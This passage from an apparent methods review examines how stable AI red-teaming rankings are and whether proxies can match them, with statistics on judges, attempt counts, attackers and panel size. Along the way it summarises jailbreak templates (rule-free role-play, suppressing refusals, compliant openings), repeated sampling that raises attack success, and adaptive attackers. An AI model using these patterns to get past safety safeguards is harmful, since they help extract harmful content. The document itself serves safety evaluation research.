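The same limit applies to null results. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between any of the safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks after adjusting for knowledge. For AgentHarm, the estimate was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.23, which is consistent with either a strong trade-off between safety and usefulness or none. They rightly say that the result doesn't show the two to be unrelated.

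### The agreement that held

AgentHarm safety correlated much more strongly with safety on a jailbreak test, at 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for knowledge. For this test, Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a collection for testing jailbreaks, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. One template contains an instruction to play a character without rules, another to avoid the usual phrases of refusal, and the third to begin the answer in a compliant way.

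The pattern was clear only with all three templates. With the role-playing template alone, the correlation was 0.50, and 11 of the 22 models tied for first place because they refused every request. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score.

The p-value was 0.0005, and multiplying it by nine, the number of comparisons of this kind, gives about 0.005, still well below 0.05. But Wang and colleagues don't claim that the result passes a correction for multiple comparisons, because they added comparisons as results came in and because this p-value treats the 19 models as separate observations. They preferred to resample developers. They went through every possible draw of eight developers from the eight in the panel, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation each time using all the models of the developers drawn. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.17 to 0.97.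 This interval excludes zero, but it is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to an almost perfect one.

Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, one with tools and one in conversation, and OpenAI models graded both. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that two tests of harmful compliance rank models similarly, but not that either measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the agreement, since replacing the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by a Gemini model gave a correlation of 0.67.

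Missing results are a more serious concern. Two of the 21 models, Cohere's Command R and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, had no valid AgentHarm result, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for them. The correlation, the best supported in the study, stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but if both models had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

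This is still the most encouraging result of the two studies for finding a proxy. The jailbreak templates are at least designed to break the model, so they are closer to red-teaming than the other benchmarks here. But they are fixed texts from 2023, and nobody adapted them to the models that resisted.

### Precise scores on a small panel

Measurement error in the individual scores is unlikely to explain these unstable correlations. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves 50 times, each time correlating the models' scores on the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for R-Judge specificity and 0.93 for AgentHarm.

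Half a benchmark is less precise than a whole one, so they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full test from the correlation r between its halves:

reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

For AgentHarm, this gives 1.86/1.93 = 0.96, although it has only 44 tasks. Another set of similar tasks would therefore put the models in nearly the same order. (Both halves come from the same run, so the check doesn't show whether a second run would give the same scores.)

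The correlation between these two benchmarks went from −0.64 to +0.02 even though the scores were precise. More items make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models. Similarly, the correlation between height and income in seven people would be a poor estimate of the correlation in people in general, even if both were measured without error.

An evaluator who can collect only a limited number of answers therefore has reason to test more models on fewer records. Running R-Judge's 570 shared records on seven models takes 3,990 answers. The same number would cover 18 models with about 220 records each, and the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula still predicts a reliability of about 0.97 for a test of that length. The evaluator would lose almost no precision and would have 153 pairs of models to compare instead of 21.

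## How stable the red-teaming ranking itself is

A red-teaming ranking can change with the judge, the number of attempts and the attacker, even when the scores are precise. If the ranking comes out differently each time someone measures it, a proxy can't reliably match it.

### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers 12 times, each time with a differently worded prompt. Every prompt defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

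The measured rates varied a lot with wording. DeepSeek V3 gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time under one wording and 37.5% under another. Most of the variation came from rewordings that kept the same structure and framing.

The order moved much less. The mean tau between the rankings from two wordings was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. On average, two wordings therefore disagreed on less than one of the 15 pairs. In the published rates, six of the 12 wordings give the same order, and each of the others differs from it by one tie or one swap of neighbours.

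The clearest reversals were in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer than GLM-5 under nine wordings, less safe under two and level under one. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and in 84% of the resamples at least two wordings disagreed about this pair. This percentage makes disagreement look more common than it is, because one conflicting pair of wordings among the 66 possible pairs is enough to count a resample. In the published rates, 18 of the 66 pairs put the two models in opposite orders.

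DeepSeek V3 stayed in last place throughout. Zhang says MiniMax M2's position as the safest model was equally stable, but the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 differed between wordings in about half of the resamples.

Much of the variation in the rates came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The rate of harmful answers to these requests varied by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. Leaving copyright requests out of the criterion would probably make the rates steadier.

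The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is right. The judge was also one of the six models under test. When Zhang split the wordings among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, which corresponds to about two of the 15 model pairs being reversed. Each judge model received different wordings, so the wordings may explain part of the drop.

Helm and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger panel, where the rankings from their phrase matcher and their language-model judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.87. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.68, so the two judges disagree on the order of roughly one pair of models in six. In Beyer and colleagues' work, the ranking from direct prompting had a tau of 0.83 with the ranking from the full ensemble of attacks. The comparison is loose because the panels differ, but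 it suggests that changing the judge can reorder models as much as replacing compute-intensive attacks with plain requests.

### Answers that are neither harmful nor a refusal

Judges disagree most about answers that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe. A weak model may reply to a harmful request with gibberish, or with a fluent paragraph about something else. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, and studied how such answers affect the rankings. They scored harmful answers 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1.

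Two invented models show the problem.

| Model | Harmful | Safe | Ambiguous | Score if ambiguous counts as 0 | As 0.5 | As 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5% | 20% | 75% | 20% | 57.5% | 95% |
| L | 30% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

K ranks as less safe than L under the first two rules but much safer under the third, although all three rules score the same answers. Studies that report an ASR also choose a rule, often without mentioning it. A phrase matcher counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a classifier that looks for harmful content counts it as a failed attack.

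Shaik and colleagues recomputed the rankings, first scoring ambiguous answers at several values between 0 and 1, then leaving them out. They also ran a check with two judges on 16 of the models.

| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous answers, GPT-4o as judge | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous answers, Llama 3.1 405B as judge | 47% | 3% |
| Mean range of a model's rank, GPT-4o | 7.44 places | 0.75 places |
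| Mean range of a model's rank, Llama | 4.50 places | 1.19 places |

On HarmBench with GPT-4o as judge, changing only how ambiguous answers were counted moved the average model more than seven places in the ranking of 16.

Shaik and colleagues regard the Simple Safety Tests as the more stable benchmark, and they are right in that its ranking hardly depends on how ambiguous answers are treated. But the ranking may still depend on who judges the clear answers. The two judges directly contradicted each other (one said harmful, the other safe) on 11% of the answers to the Simple Safety Tests, compared with only 4% of those to HarmBench.

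Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers on AirBench, another benchmark in the study, so the problem is probably small for leading models. It is more serious for a panel that mixes very small models with large ones, because an incoherent model can rank among the safest or the least safe.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR is an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing the two-year survival rate for a new treatment with the three-year rate for an old one wouldn't show which is better, even in a larger trial, because the two rates estimate different quantities. Their NeurIPS position paper gives two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of ASRs.

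They call the first condition conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the two ASRs must themselves be comparable. To define such a quantity, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests matter, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The number of attempts is part of this definition. If each answer to a request is harmful with probability p, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

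1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

One published comparison scored GCG on a single answer to each request, while a new attack generated 392 answers and kept the most promising one. The new attack reached an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a high setting for randomness. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model. Much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks may therefore come from trying many times.

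The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the ASR must measure what it is supposed to measure. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but they include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that refuses such questions gets a lower ASR without being any safer.

The judge can violate it too, even if it is equally accurate on every model. Suppose a model's true ASR is α. The judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful answers (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). The expected ASR is then

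TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers, but the models' measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Harmful answers recognised | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 16% | 46% |
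| Second model | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The remedy is to check the judge separately on each model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, using 600 hand-labelled answers. Their automated judging missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3. These misses make both models look safer than they are, but they should hardly affect the order because the two rates are so close.

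### One attempt or a hundred

The number of attempts per request can reverse a ranking even with a perfect judge and unlimited requests. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of answering any request harmfully on each attempt, while model B always answers 10% of requests harmfully and never the rest. With one attempt per request, red-teaming succeeds on 2% of requests for A and 10% for B, so A ranks as safer. With six independent attempts, it succeeds on about 11% for A and still 10% for B, so B ranks as safer.

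| Attempts per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

A looks safer with up to five attempts, and B looks safer with six or more. Both rankings are correct, because someone who asks once is more likely to get a harmful answer from B, while someone prepared to ask a hundred times will get nearly anything from A.

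Single-attempt ASR depends only on the average probability of success across requests, while ASR over many attempts depends mostly on how many requests have any chance of success. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings. The ASR over 49 attempts rose with the randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

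A proxy that uses one answer per request would therefore rank A and B in the opposite order from a criterion that uses 727 candidate prompts per request, as Beyer and colleagues' did. Their high tau suggests such reversals were uncommon on their panel. A researcher can check for reversals by saving the result of every attempt and comparing the rankings after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### Noise from the choice of requests

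A finite set of requests adds chance errors. If two models have true ASRs of p₁ and p₂, and each answers n independent requests, the probability that the measured ASRs come out in the right order is approximately

Φ((p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)),

where p₂ is the larger ASR and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie counts as half right.

| True ASRs | 100 requests | 300 requests | 1,000 requests |
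|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 86% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% and 12% | 67% | 78% | 92% |
| 50% and 55% | 76% | 89% | 99% |

With 100 requests, red-teaming ranks two models with true rates of 10% and 15% in the wrong order about one time in seven. When that happens, Kendall's tau penalizes a proxy that orders them correctly.

The table assumes that each model gets its own random requests. Most studies send the same requests to every model, which usually makes the ranking more stable, because a request that is hard for one model to refuse tends to be hard for the others. In the extreme case, the model at 15% fails on every request that the model at 10% fails on, plus some others. The order can then never reverse, and with 100 requests the two models tie only 0.6% of the time. Near-copies among the requests make the ranking less stable, because 100 variations on 20 ideas carry much less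 information than 100 separate ideas.

### Estimating a noise ceiling

These errors limit the tau that even an excellent proxy can reach. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement one can expect, given that the criterion's own ranking changes when it is measured again. For five invented models with true ASRs of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18%, applying the formula above to all ten pairs gives these average taus.

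| Comparison | Average tau |
|---|---|
| True ranking with a ranking measured on 300 requests | 0.76 |
| Two rankings, each measured on its own 300 requests | 0.61 |
| Two rankings, each measured on its own 150 requests | 0.44 |

A proxy that knew the true order would score only 0.76 on average. A researcher with a target of 0.8 would probably reject it.

Repeating the red-teaming and comparing the two rankings gives a tau of 0.61, which is lower than the ceiling because both rankings contain errors. If red-teaming orders a pair correctly with probability P, that pair contributes 2P − 1 to the expected tau with the true ranking and (2P − 1)² to the expected tau between two repetitions. The ceiling therefore can't be higher than the square root of the tau between repetitions, which here is √0.61 = 0.78, just above the actual ceiling of 0.76.

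The same reasoning applies to the judge. If Zhang's 12 wordings are a fair sample of the wordings a researcher might choose, the choice of wording alone limits a proxy to an expected tau of about √0.89 = 0.94. For the mixture of wordings and judge models, the limit is √0.74 = 0.86.

These limits apply to tau-a and to proxies whose errors are independent of the criterion's. A proxy that uses the same requests and judge as the criterion can exceed these limits by making the same mistakes, so a tau above them is a warning sign of shared errors.

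In practice nobody knows the true ASRs, so the ceiling has to come from the data. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, used a convenient procedure for capability tests. Their tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a given use. They wanted to know whether eight models would rank the same on the retrieved questions as on an established benchmark for that use. Some disagreement was bound to come from the small number of retrieved questions, so they measured how much:

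1. Draw as many questions at random from the established benchmark as the tool retrieved.
2. Rank the eight models on this sample.
3. Compute tau between this ranking and the ranking on the whole benchmark.
4. Repeat this 50 times and average the results.

If the average is 0.8 and the retrieved questions reach 0.75, the small number of questions explains most of the disagreement. If the retrieved questions reach only 0.2, they probably measure something else.

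The method of Diddee and colleagues also works for red-teaming results, and requires no new attacks if the result for each request is on file. But the sample is part of the full set, which inflates the agreement between their rankings. Even if all the models were equally safe, the ranking from a random half of the requests would have an average tau of about 0.5 with the full ranking, and the ranking from a random tenth would have about 0.2. The method is therefore most reliable when the sample is much smaller than the full set.

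Wang and colleagues split the requests into two separate halves, which avoids the overlap but makes the agreement too low (0.44 in the table). They corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which wasn't designed for tau. With enough money, the simplest solution is to red-team on 600 requests and compare two halves of 300.

Splitting the requests measures only the noise from the choice of requests. Both halves share a judge and an attacker, so a criterion can pass this check and still give a different ranking under another judge. Scoring the stored answers again with a second judge takes little extra work and would reveal such a difference. Measuring the randomness in the attack algorithm requires running the attacks again, at least on some of the models.

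### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attack prompts is the easiest criterion to repeat, but it is the least like a real attacker, who learns from each refusal. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive testing on seven leading models. In their adaptive system, one language model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the response. The system then uses the results to choose the next test. For comparison, they sent the original prompts to each target unchanged.

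Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate than fixed prompts did in every model. The gap was widest in tests of agents, where fixed prompts found almost no failures, so only adaptive testing could rank the models. But the adaptive ranking depended on the type of test. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had the lowest failure rate in the agent tests, but its lead was smaller on tests derived from jailbreak and harm benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the most vulnerable models in every type of test.

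An adaptive attacker gives each model a different test, which makes the failure rates hard to compare. Suppose there are ten kinds of risk. One model fails 90% of the tests of one kind and none of the others, while a second model fails 20% of every kind. If the tests are spread evenly, their failure rates are 9% and 20%. If the attacker finds each model's weakest area and runs half of its tests there, the rates become 45% and 20%, which reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their rates describe what the search found, not how often failures would occur in use.

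Many of these failures also have little to do with harmful compliance, because the system counts unsupported claims, misplaced certainty and excessive refusal as failures too. These problems were more common than successful jailbreaks in the tests based on harm benchmarks. A researcher would have to separate out the harmful answers before using these failure rates to test a proxy that measures refusal.

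Adaptive results depend heavily on the attacker as well. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 combinations of seven attackers and seven judges. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge for 5.6%. The failure rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and no more than 26% with any other attacker.

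Because Kimi was the only target, the experiment doesn't show whether a different attacker would change the order of models. If GPT-5.5 found more failures in every model, the ranking might stay the same. Running two or three attackers against the whole panel and computing tau between the resulting rankings would show how much the order depends on the attacker.

### An attack can be too strong

A stronger attacker isn't automatically a better criterion. Kaur makes the point in terms of evidence. Suppose a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q₁ and against a safe one with probability q₀. If it fails, that failure carries

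|log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

bits of evidence that the model is safe. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this is 3.17 bits. With both at 0.9, it is zero, because the attack fails equally rarely against either kind of model.

The same problem affects rankings. If the odds of a successful attack differ by a factor of three between two models, a medium-strength attack might succeed on 37% of requests against one and 63% against the other. Testing 100 requests per model would almost always put them in the right order. A much stronger attack might succeed on 97% and 99%. The odds still differ by a factor of three, but 100 requests per model now give the right order only about 83% of the time. If the attack succeeds on every request against both models, adding more requests won't separate them.

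The best attack for ranking a panel therefore succeeds about half the time on the models that need to be told apart. A panel that ranges from very weak to very strong models may need several attacks of different strengths, or a measure of how much effort it takes to break each model.

### Human red-teamers

Developers worry most about skilled human attackers, so red-teaming by skilled people would be the most convincing criterion. A brief search found no study that ranked many models by having human red-teamers attack them under the same rules.

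Such a study would be difficult to run. Red-teamers get better with practice, so the models they attack last would seem less safe unless each person gets a different random order. They also differ in skill, so each of them should attack every model, which quickly becomes expensive. Estimating a noise ceiling would require at least two separate teams.

The available comparisons mostly measure how strong the attacks are. In OpenAI's report on GPT-Red, the system wrote new attacks for test environments that already contained attacks by human red-teamers. Its attacks had a substantially higher average ASR than the human ones. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general. A higher ASR also doesn't show that GPT-Red would rank models in the same order as people do.

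For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 known components. They combined the components at random in 1,000 cases and according to the judgment of one experienced human red-teamer in another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
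|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

The expert's attacks succeeded far more often but ranked the models in the same order. Timm and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of the two sets of attacks. That correlation is based on ten data points, Grok and Gemini in five areas each, so it mainly shows that both sets found the same weak spots in those two models. The expert also chose all 500 attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to any one model, so the comparison tests human judgment rather than human red-teaming.

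### Ranking models by the attacker's cost

The cost column avoids some of the problems with ASR. An evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of attempts, because every attempt adds to the cost. Cost also separates models that all break eventually, as long as some take more work than others. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

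Ranking models by attack cost introduces its own distortions. Universal attacks were 3.5 times as common on Grok as on Gemini, but finding one cost almost five times as much on Gemini. Part of the cost difference presumably comes from what developers charge for access, so a developer might look safer by this measure just by raising its prices. The costs also apply only to this set of components, and an attacker with a better method would pay less.

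The cost ranking is also incomplete for the two most robust models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have only lower bounds, and the model with the higher bound isn't necessarily safer. The leaderboard therefore orders only five of the six pairs among its four models, and a proxy that agreed with all five would have a tau-a of only 5/6, or 0.83. Ordering the last pair would require breaking at least one of the two models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, citing their cost, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

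## How many models a stable correlation needs

### Counting every possible order

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks four models, which is too few for any rank correlation to be statistically significant in a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level. If the proxy were unrelated to the criterion, each of the 24 possible orders would be equally likely, so the two rankings would match perfectly (tau = 1) one time in 24 and be exact opposites (tau = -1) one time in 24. The two-sided p-value for a perfect match includes both cases, so it is 2/24, or about 0.083.

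A researcher who declared in advance that only positive agreement counts could halve the p-value to 0.042, which is below the 0.05 threshold. But the two-sided value is usually fairer, because a perfect reversal would probably have seemed worth publishing too, as the apparent trade-offs between agent benchmarks did.

With five models there are 120 orders, and perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120 = 0.017. One swapped pair of neighbours lowers tau to 0.80. There are four ways to make such a swap, so five orders agree at least this well and five disagree at least this badly, and the p-value is 10/120 = 0.083. A single mistake is enough to lose significance. The same counting for slightly larger panels gives these limits:

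| Models | Pairs | Most discordant pairs allowed | Smallest significant tau | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 28 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 0.51 | 0.047 |

These counts assume no ties. Ties reduce the number of distinct arrangements, sometimes drastically. In the results of Li and colleagues, ten of 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent and only Grok scored higher. The correlation therefore depends only on which of 11 positions the other benchmark gives Grok. Even if that benchmark also ranked Grok last, the two-sided p-value would be 2/11 = 0.18, so no benchmark could have agreed significantly with InjecAgent on those models.

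For larger panels, counting orders by hand is impractical, but the spread of tau is known. If two rankings of n models are unrelated and have no ties, tau has a mean of zero and a variance of

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

| Models | Standard deviation of tau | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With ten models, a useless proxy can easily get a tau of 0.25 or -0.25 by chance. With 50 models, a tau of 0.19 is significant, but it means the proxy orders only about 60% of pairs correctly. Significance shows only that the proxy is probably better than a coin flip, and replacing red-teaming requires a much better proxy than that.

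### Estimating tau instead of ruling out zero

A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives a range of plausible values for tau among models in general. It matters to anyone who will apply the proxy to a new model. (A buyer choosing among exactly the ten models in the panel could take their tau as it stands and worry only about noise in the scores.)

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, describe a simple method. They take the variance it needs from work by Fieller, Hartley and Pearson in 1957. The method first stretches tau with the inverse hyperbolic tangent,

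z = ½ ln((1 + tau)/(1 − tau)),

because the spread of z depends much less on the true correlation than the spread of tau does. The variance of z is approximately 0.437/(n − 4), so the 95% interval for z is

z ± 1.96 √(0.437/(n − 4)).

The hyperbolic tangent then converts both ends back to the scale of tau. If tau is 0.60 on 20 models, z is 0.693 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.437/16) = 0.324, so the interval for z runs from 0.369 to 1.017. The interval for tau is therefore 0.35 to 0.77.

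| Models | 95% interval for a tau of 0.60 | Share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 0.35 to 0.77 | 68% to 88% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 73% to 85% |

All three results are statistically significant, but the result on ten models is consistent both with a proxy that ranks two in five pairs of models in the wrong order and with one that does so for one in twelve.

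The method also works in reverse, to plan a study. For a desired interval width w, the number of models is approximately

n = 4 × 0.437 × (1 − tau²)² × (1.96/w)² + 4.

With an expected tau of 0.60 and a margin of about 0.10 on either side, the interval width w is 0.20 and the required number of models n is 73. Bonett and Wright's tables give 35 models for a margin of 0.15 and 280 for a margin of 0.05, so halving the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 takes roughly four times as many models. Fewer models are needed when the expected correlation is higher. For a margin of 0.10, the number falls from 143 at a tau of 0.30 to 27 at a tau of 0.80.

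Switching to Spearman's rho doesn't help. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.60 corresponds to a rho of about 0.80, and estimating a rho of 0.80 to within 0.10 takes 72 models, according to the same tables.

A developer may care less about tau's exact value than about whether it exceeds a useful minimum, such as 0.50, where the proxy orders three pairs in four correctly. The lower end of the interval would clear 0.50 with about 10 models if the observed tau were 0.80, 21 if it were 0.70, and 86 if it were 0.60. Hardly any realistic panel would include 86 models, so a borderline proxy would be very hard to confirm.

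### Where the formula stops working

Bonett and Wright say the variance of 0.437/(n − 4) is accurate only for taus below 0.80 in absolute value. They also cite simulations by Long and Cliff in which the interval worked reasonably well with more than ten models. If tau is 1, z is infinite and the formula gives no interval. The formula is also meant for tau-a, so with many ties it only roughly estimates the uncertainty in tau-b.

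The formula also assumes that the scores would follow a joint normal distribution after some order-preserving transformation. This matters because distributions with the same true tau can differ in how much tau varies from sample to sample, as Daniels and Kendall (1947) showed in *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists*. The variance can be as large as approximately 2(1 − tau²)/n. For a tau of 0.60 and 20 models, that is a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.11 under the normal assumption.

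The variance gets close to this maximum when a few models cause nearly all the disagreement. Suppose a proxy orders most models perfectly, but one model in ten is a misfit that the proxy ranks wrongly against every other model. A panel of 20 with two misfits has 37 discordant pairs and a tau of 0.61, for which the formula gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.78. But another random panel of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing no misfits, which gives a tau of 1, and a 13% chance of containing four or more, which gives a tau of at most 0.26. The Qwen 3.5 models in SSP-Bench came close to this pattern, since the fixed tests ranked them last and the new prompts ranked them near the top.

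A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for tau without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws n models at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and computes tau. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap works better when there are many ties, when tau is above 0.80, or when a few models cause most of the discordant pairs. However, a model drawn twice ties with its own copy. These ties multiply tau-a by (n − 1)/n on average, which lowers it from 0.60 to 0.54 with ten models. Leaving those pairs out of the count corrects this.

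But a bootstrap can only reuse the models in the panel. If the two rankings agree perfectly on five models, they agree perfectly in every resample, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1. This happens even if the rankings would disagree on models outside the panel.

### The published correlations with intervals

The table shows the formula's results for the correlations reported in the studies above, with every model treated as independent. "Uncertain" marks panels whose size is unclear from the published text.

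| Study | Comparison | Models | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Direct prompting with six-attack ensemble | 33 (uncertain) | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| | The same, if only the named models entered | 24 (uncertain) | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| | Better of the other two proxies | 33 (uncertain) | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| | Weaker of the other two proxies | 33 (uncertain) | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
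| Deniz and colleagues | Seven refusal tests with new prompts | 20 (uncertain) | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| | All nine tests with new prompts | 20 (uncertain) | −0.02 | −0.33 to 0.30 |
| | HELM's mean with new prompts | 10 | 0.60 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| | All nine tests, same ten models | 10 | 0.47 | −0.02 to 0.78 |
| Kaiyom and colleagues | Plain requests with GCG | 9 | 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo with ODCV-Bench (tau-b) | 12 | −0.53 | −0.78 to −0.13 |
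| Wang and colleagues | R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm | 18 | 0.08 | −0.26 to 0.40 |

Direct prompting has the strongest result by a wide margin. Its tau of 0.83 is slightly beyond the range where the formula is accurate, so the second decimal of its interval is unreliable. But even with the largest possible variance, the lower end of the interval for 33 independent models would be about 0.56, well above zero. The models' independence matters much more than whether the comparison included 20, 24 or 33 of them.

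The two comparisons on ten models show that a significance test adds little. HELM's mean has a p-value of 0.017 and aiXamine's nine-test average has one of 0.073, so only the first is significant. Yet their intervals overlap almost completely, and neither interval gives much information about how good the proxy is.

Deniz and colleagues published their own intervals for the correlations on 20 models. Their interval for the refusal tests, 0.48 to 0.84, is about as wide as the one in the table. Their interval for all nine tests, −0.39 to 0.36, is about 20% wider than the formula's, as one would expect when a few models account for most of the disagreement.

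Helm and colleagues have the largest panel of any study here, with 79 models, but published no tau between predicted and actual attack success. If the models were independent, a tau of 0.60 would have an interval of 0.50 to 0.69, narrower than any other study's at the same tau.

### Why related models make the interval too narrow

For ten models with a tau of 0.60, the formula gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.84. Adding an exact copy of each model under a new name makes a panel of 20 entries, in which every pair of different models appears four times. Tau is still 0.60, excluding the ten pairs of identical copies, but the interval narrows to 0.35 to 0.77. With five copies of each model it is 0.46 to 0.71, about a third of its original width, even though the copies add no new measurements.

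Models from the same family differ, but they share training data, safety training and often most of their weights. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which participants attacked AI agents with hidden instructions, and concludes that a model's family and training recipe seem to determine its robustness more than its general capability does. If so, a second model from the same family adds much less evidence than a model from a different family would.

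Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. For an average, they often divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of people per household and c, between 0 and 1, is how similar members of a household are. This is only a rough guide for tau. Beyer and colleagues compared models from six families. If these were the 24 named models, there were four per family on average, and with a similarity of 0.5 they would be equivalent to about ten independent models (24/2.5). The interval for direct prompting would then be roughly 0.58 to 0.94 instead of 0.72 to 0.90.

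That is still a good proxy at worst. The same adjustment would do much more damage to a tau of 0.60.

### Resampling whole families

Instead of guessing the similarity, a researcher can let the data show it by resampling families:

1. Group the models into families.
2. Draw as many families as the panel contains, at random and allowing repeats, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
3. Keep all the models of each family drawn and compute tau, leaving out pairs in which a model meets its own copy.
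4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If related models behave alike, whole blocks of pairs now appear and disappear together, which widens the interval. In the duplicated panel above, each model and its copies would form one family, so adding copies would no longer shrink the interval.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Bonett and Wright's formula for rho, with the number of models reduced by one to account for the adjustment for knowledge, gives an interval of 0.33 to 0.90. Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, which is 40% wider.

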